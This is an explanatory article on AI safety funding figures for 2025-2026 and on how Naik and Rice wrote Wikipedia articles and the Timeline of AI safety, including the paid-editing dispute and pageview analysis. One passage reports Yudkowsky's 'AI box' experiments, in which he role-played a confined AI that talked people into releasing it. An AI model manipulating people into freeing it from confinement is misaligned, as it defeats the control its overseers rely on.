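Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, has the most detailed current figures. Many of the figures are estimates, and a few grants appear under more than one funder.

| Funder | Main source of money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Tuna and Moskovitz | $409 million | $1 billion |
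| OpenAI Foundation | Stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45 million |
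| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | Various | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Its $409 million includes $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, and without that fund its share would be 67%. The true figure could also be higher, because its public database probably omits some of that year's AI grants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, more than the $324 million the database lists for its entire AI fund. The other rows have smaller problems. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money to AI, so counting only that share would lower the fund's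 row by roughly $5 million.

For 2026, Coefficient Giving's expected share is 54%. This is less certain, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks and several other entries are targets or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants.

If the forecasts hold, total funding will more than triple in a year, but most of the donors aren't new. In July, Manifund noted in an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Coefficient Giving argued for more donors in its post *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, explaining that Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, wasn't well placed to support some areas and organizations.

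Adding funders to the list doesn't always add independent money. Moskovitz co-funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round with Tallinn and is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended.

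## How did Naik and Rice write the history of AI safety?

Naik began by paying people to write history for Wikipedia, mostly on topics that had little to do with AI. Rice wrote a timeline of global health and an article on Open Philanthropy. Sanchez wrote timelines of malaria and cholera, and Jesse Clifton, another paid writer, covered animal welfare in several countries. When Naik advertised for more writers in April 2016, he asked for articles on global health, migration, animal welfare and individual organizations. He didn't list AI safety, although he offered to pay for a page on any organization that Open Philanthropy had funded.

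Global health had gone from a fringe idea to the safe choice for donors, and he thought its history might show how the same could happen to newer causes. One of his examples was concern about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

### The Wikipedia dispute

Naik disclosed the payments in his advertisement and his public records. In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, changed its terms of use to ban paid editing by anyone who doesn't disclose an employer or affiliation, according to *Articles tagged*, a page of The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper.

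Under the 2024 wording of Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, paid editors should not only disclose their conflict but also propose changes for others to review and send new articles through Articles for Creation, where reviewers check drafts before publication. Rice said that Naik taught him Wikipedia's basic rules and reviewed his pages before they went up. Naik had edited Wikipedia for years and could spot a missing citation, but he was also paying for the articles and had usually suggested their subjects.

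In March 2017 the payments caused a controversy among Wikipedia editors, who discussed them on two noticeboards, one for conflicts of interest and one for incidents that may need an administrator. Naik writes that his sponsorship then came to "an abrupt end". Much of the paid content stayed on Wikipedia, but he and Rice almost lost the text of several articles in a mass deletion before recovering it. They had been keeping copies elsewhere, partly with software that backed up the pages automatically.

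Naik concluded that many of Wikipedia's rules make sense but that editors often apply them badly. He has since warned other effective altruists that citing noble goals or page views will only make a hostile editor more suspicious, and that recruiting writers on outside sites can lead to accusations of canvassing. The warnings fit his own case, since he had recruited on the EA Forum and paid one writer by the page view. But they also draw on his other years of editing, so they don't show what editors told him in 2017.

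### Counting Wikipedia's readers

Naik had been measuring Wikipedia's audience since 2014, at first to find out how many people read his own articles. *Wikipedia Views* dates his website of the same name to April through July of that year. He built part of it while some work he had been doing for MIRI was ending. Visitors can enter several articles and compare their views by month or year.

Naik (2015), in *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)*, reported an unexpected finding from the site's data that views of Wikipedia's desktop version had fallen by about a third between January 2013 and December 2014. Many groups of established articles had lost half to two-thirds of their views. His clearest case was the articles on colors, because news events rarely affect how many people want to read them. Monthly views of ten color articles fell from 691,000 to 260,000, or by 62%.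 Views of the four color articles he checked in Spanish and French fell by more than 60% in both languages, so English speakers switching to another edition couldn't explain the drop.

Articles on charities and foundations held up better. Naik published no figures for AI safety articles, and the closest are his figures for the articles on Good Ventures and the Thiel Foundation, two foundations whose money reached MIRI.

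| Article | Views in 2012 | Views in 2013 | Views in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly | 2,600 | 8,300 | 11,000 |
| Good Ventures | 3,000 | 8,600 | 9,900 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 4,300 | 6,300 | 5,900 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 1,600 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Thiel Foundation | 1,100 | 1,500 | 3,600 |
| VillageReach | 2,200 | 1,900 | 1,700 |

Naik created all of these articles except the one on the Against Malaria Foundation.

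Bots, the programs that visit pages automatically, can especially distort small numbers like these. The official estimate at the time was that bots made about 15% of all views, but a bot may visit an obscure article as often as a popular one. Naik suggested a minimum of perhaps three bot visits a day, or about 1,100 a year. That would be 10% of GiveDirectly's views in 2014 and nearly two-thirds of VillageReach's. At the $1 per 500 views that Naik paid Chen for new articles, bots alone could have earned Chen about $2 a year for each page.

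Phone use also distorts the counts, because Naik's figures left out Wikipedia's mobile site. Nobody had mobile data on individual articles before September 2014. He thought the most likely explanation for the decline was that readers had moved to their phones, but he couldn't test it.

Rice and Naik returned to the question with data up to August 2016. They found that 34% of the views of articles on philanthropic foundations came from phones, but only 12% for articles on programming languages, so two articles with equal desktop counts can have quite different audiences. If a share *s* of an article's views comes from phones, its total is the desktop count divided by 1 − *s*. At those rates, 10,000 desktop views would mean about 15,200 views in all for an article on a foundation and about 11,400 for one on a programming language.

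After Rice and Naik added the mobile views, 12 of their 16 groups of articles returned to levels in the top quarter of all their months. The exceptions were the articles on colors in English, French and German, and those on sex organs. This supports the move to phones as a large part of the explanation. It doesn't rule out a real decline even in the 12 groups that recovered, because the mobile data began in July 2015, so the totals for earlier years were too low. The English mobile site was already getting 1.7 billion views a month by 2013. The desktop data changed in January 2016 to a source that appeared to remove more bots, which biased the comparison in the opposite direction.

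Redirects can also make an article's traffic look lower than it is. According to Pageviews Analysis, a tool for comparing traffic to Wikipedia articles, a view that comes through a redirect counts for the redirect and not for the article it leads to. Suppose Wikipedia editors moved an article on Open Philanthropy to the organization's new name, Coefficient Giving. Readers who followed old links would still reach the article, but its recorded views would drop.

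Current data separates out some bots. The Wikimedia Foundation puts those that identify themselves in a category called "spider" and tries to detect the rest. Analysts sometimes add their own filters. When Pew Research Center (2026) studied Wikipedia's traffic, it excluded any article that got less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from phones, since either extreme suggests bots. It also excluded the article on Cleopatra because Google's voice assistant had sent people there by using her as an example query.

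In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that Wikipedia's human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. It had first improved its bot detection and found that some traffic it had counted as human came from bots. It attributed the decline to AI and social media, and especially to search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own content. Naik had considered an early version of this explanation in 2015, when Google had begun to show facts beside its search results and Siri was answering questions from Wikipedia. He thought Google's fact boxes might explain part of the fall in views of articles about colors, but many other articles that lost readers had no such boxes.

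### A wiki of their own

Rice lists effective altruism, global health and technology startups among the topics of the Timelines Wiki in *Portfolio of Issa Rice*. He set up the wiki in 2017, the year of the dispute, and some of the sponsored work moved there, but Naik doesn't say that Rice set it up because of the dispute.

Moving from Wikipedia to Rice's wiki gave them more freedom. Under Wikipedia's rules, a subject should have independent coverage before it gets an article, and articles can't include original research. On Rice's wiki, they could write about a small organization, cite a blog post or a tweet, and include figures they had collected themselves. But they gave up Wikipedia's larger readership, which was part of why they had valued it, and the many strangers who might have corrected their mistakes.

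The longer timelines follow a common plan. Some begin with sample questions that a reader could use the page to answer. A section called "Big picture" divides the subject into periods, and the full timeline follows, with a date, an event type and a description for each entry. Notes at the end cover who built the page, where to send comments and what is still missing, and they link to information about who paid for it. That link can show that Naik funded a timeline, but not that he had once worked for one of the main organizations in the field it covers.

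### The Timeline of AI safety

Rice wrote the first version of the *Timeline of AI safety* in July 2017. Naik later expanded it considerably, and Sanchez added graphs. The retrieval dates in its citations give a rough idea of when they worked on it. Many of the early ones are from June and July 2017, and later clusters from August and September 2019 and from the spring and December of 2020 probably reflect Naik's additions. Rice prefers to write on his own computer and upload changes in bulk, so the wiki's revision history hides most of the steps. To find out who added a particular sentence, a reader has to check the more detailed histories Rice keeps with Git, a program for tracking changes to files.

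The page divides the history into five periods. Until 1950 there was only fiction about dangerous machines, and from 1950 to 2000 scientists also began to speculate about them. The third period, from 2000 to 2012, covers the first AI safety organizations and their close ties to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. From 2013 to 2022 the field separated from transhumanism and became more mainstream. The last period begins in late 2022 with the release of ChatGPT, which brought competition among AI companies, calls for a pause and more attention from governments.

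For the years before 2000, Rice and Naik tried to include all the important fiction and speculation. The earliest entry, from around 1630 to 1650, is the story of the Golem of Chełm, an artificial man who grows until he crushes his maker. For 2000 onward, they were more selective and looked for commentary that was notable or had changed the discussion in a particular community. Besides Open Philanthropy's grants, they tried to list the launch of every AI safety organization.

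Naik and Rice relied a lot on MIRI for their view of the early history. Six entries from before 1980 cite a list of early ideas about AI risk that Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, published in 2012. Four later entries, including two on books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, cite a post he wrote for MIRI in 2013. These were sensible sources because few other people had collected such material, but a book that Muehlhauser missed was less likely to be included. The entry on a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener notes its similarity to the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. Jonah Sinick, Naik's partner at Cognito Mentoring, had pointed out the similarity.

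The choice of entries reflects the same perspective. Three entries dated between 2002 and 2005 describe Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into letting it out. He succeeded each time. The editors left out other AI box experiments because they had no dates for them, but mentioned them in the page's list of missing items.

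Gradual changes are harder to date. The editors wanted to record the shift from the term "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment", but they couldn't settle on an event to represent it. They also wanted to say when the different approaches to alignment appeared, and to include more work by technical researchers such as Abram Demski and Paul Christiano. In one note, the writer admits to not knowing enough to decide which of Demski's ideas matter most. As a result, readers will find it easier to learn when an organization started or a book came out than how the research developed.

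The list of missing items may be partly out of date. It still includes the launch of Ought, a research group, even though the page's summary of 2018 mentions it.

The editors also tried to measure interest in the field by counting results on Google Scholar. For "artificial intelligence safety" they found 683 from 1980 and 52,700 from 2019. Their searches were evidently too broad, since "friendly artificial intelligence" returned 463 results from 1980, about two decades before Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Many of those papers must have used the words in some other sense. The totals may reflect the growth of AI research as a whole more than interest in AI safety.

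Readers have used the timeline in a similar way. In December 2017 Evan Sandhoefner posted a screenshot on Twitter of the part up to 2002, which took up only a fifth of the page, to show how fast the field was speeding up. The field surely was growing, but the length of the page is a poor measure of how fast, because a funder that publishes every grant gives the editors many more events to enter than one that doesn't. The timeline also cites the Donations List Website's page of Open Philanthropy donations 29 times, so its grant entries aren't an independent check on that site. If Naik and Rice entered a wrong amount there, they could easily have copied it into the timeline.

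When Rice shared the yearly highlights with AI safety researchers, one reader asked why he had started in 2013 and said the earlier speculation was more interesting. Only the full timeline covered that speculation. Another reader wanted a similar timeline for the near-term engineering of safe autonomous systems, a neighboring field that the page covers only briefly.

### Organizations and recent years

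The page links to separate timelines of MIRI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford University. It lists timelines of organizations that build AI under a different heading.

Even the main page covers some organizations in more detail than others. The entry for MIRI's founding gives the exact day, July 27, 2000, and names the three founders. It also quotes the mission from the group's tax form, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI thus began as a project to build the kind of system it later warned about. The entry for FHI's founding is one sentence long and gives only the year, 2005.

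OpenAI was harder to classify. In the highlights for 2015, the editors describe its founding as a sign that AI safety was becoming mainstream. By 2023, they include it among the companies in an "arms race" to release AI products. They left the earlier description in place, which preserves some of the optimism people had about OpenAI at the time.

The yearly highlights stop at 2023. In a copy of the page saved in May 2026, the full timeline ends on May 28, 2025. Its last nine entries are about seven publications, a summit and an interview. None is about a grant or a new organization, although those were two of the main things the editors set out to record.

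Several of these entries describe events as people in AI safety saw them. The one on the Paris AI summit of February 2025 mostly explains why safety advocates considered it a major step backward. Another covers a blog post arguing that advocates should try to persuade the public instead of insiders, and mentions commenters who disagreed. The final entry covers an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared AI to a train that people can steer but can't stop. The editors added that the analogy had drawn criticism because trains have brakes.
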